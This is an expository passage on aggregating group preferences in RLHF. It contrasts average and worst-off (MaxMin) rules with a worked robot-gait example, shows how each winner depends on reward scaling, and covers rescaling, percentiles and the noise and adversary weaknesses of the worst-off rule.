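MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), trains the policy to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group. The formula is the same as the worst-case rule for ensembles, but a low reward in an ensemble reflects doubt about one true reward, whereas here it means that a group dislikes the result.

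Suppose a robot has to use one of three gaits in a building where 60% of people prefer speed and 40% prefer smoothness.

| Gait | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Smooth | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The fast gait wins under the average, and the moderate gait wins under the worst-off rule. Both results assume that a reward of 2 means the same thing for each group, and comparisons can't establish this. If we double the rewards of the 40%, their ranking stays the same, but the averages become 2.4, 2.8 and 2.4, and the moderate gait wins. If we instead subtract 3 from every reward of the 60%, none of their predicted preferences changes, but the fast gait now has the highest minimum. The winner under the average depends on each group's scale, and the winner under the worst-off rule also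 depends on each group's zero point.

As with skilled and unskilled annotators, a wide scale may reflect careful answers rather than strong preferences. Averaging would then give someone who answers five times as consistently five times the influence. Recording who gave each label doesn't solve this. In the two hypothetical populations that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, we could know exactly who prefers $A$ and who prefers $B$ without knowing how strong anyone's preference is.

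Developers therefore have to choose a common scale. They could set each group's favourite option to 1 and its least favourite to 0. In the example, the fast gait still wins on average. But if we add a fourth option, falling over, which the 60% rate at −12 and the 40% at −1, the rescaled averages become 0.70 for the fast gait, 0.83 for the moderate one and 0.85 for the smooth one, so the smooth gait wins even though the robot would never choose the added option.

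Developers could also replace each reward with its percentile in the person's own ranking, which requires no assumption about the strength of preferences. But averaging these percentiles gives the Borda count again, the rule that developers collected personal data to replace. To do better, they need information about strength, for example from asking people how long they would wait for a smoother robot. Treating a minute of one person's time as equal to a minute of another's is still a value judgement, but it is explicit.

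The worst-off rule has two further weaknesses when it covers individuals instead of groups. First, it tends to select people whose estimated rewards are too low by chance. In the simple model with four labels per person, personal estimates have a standard error of 1. If 100 people had identical rewards, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 too low on average, and the policy would favor someone who isn't worse off. Shrinkage with a weight of 0.2 reduces this error to 0.5, and estimating rewards for large groups also reduces it. Second, the rule gives power to anyone who reverses every label. It can mistake an adversary for a neglected minority, which is the opposite of signed trust's error, and let the adversary veto what everyone else wants.
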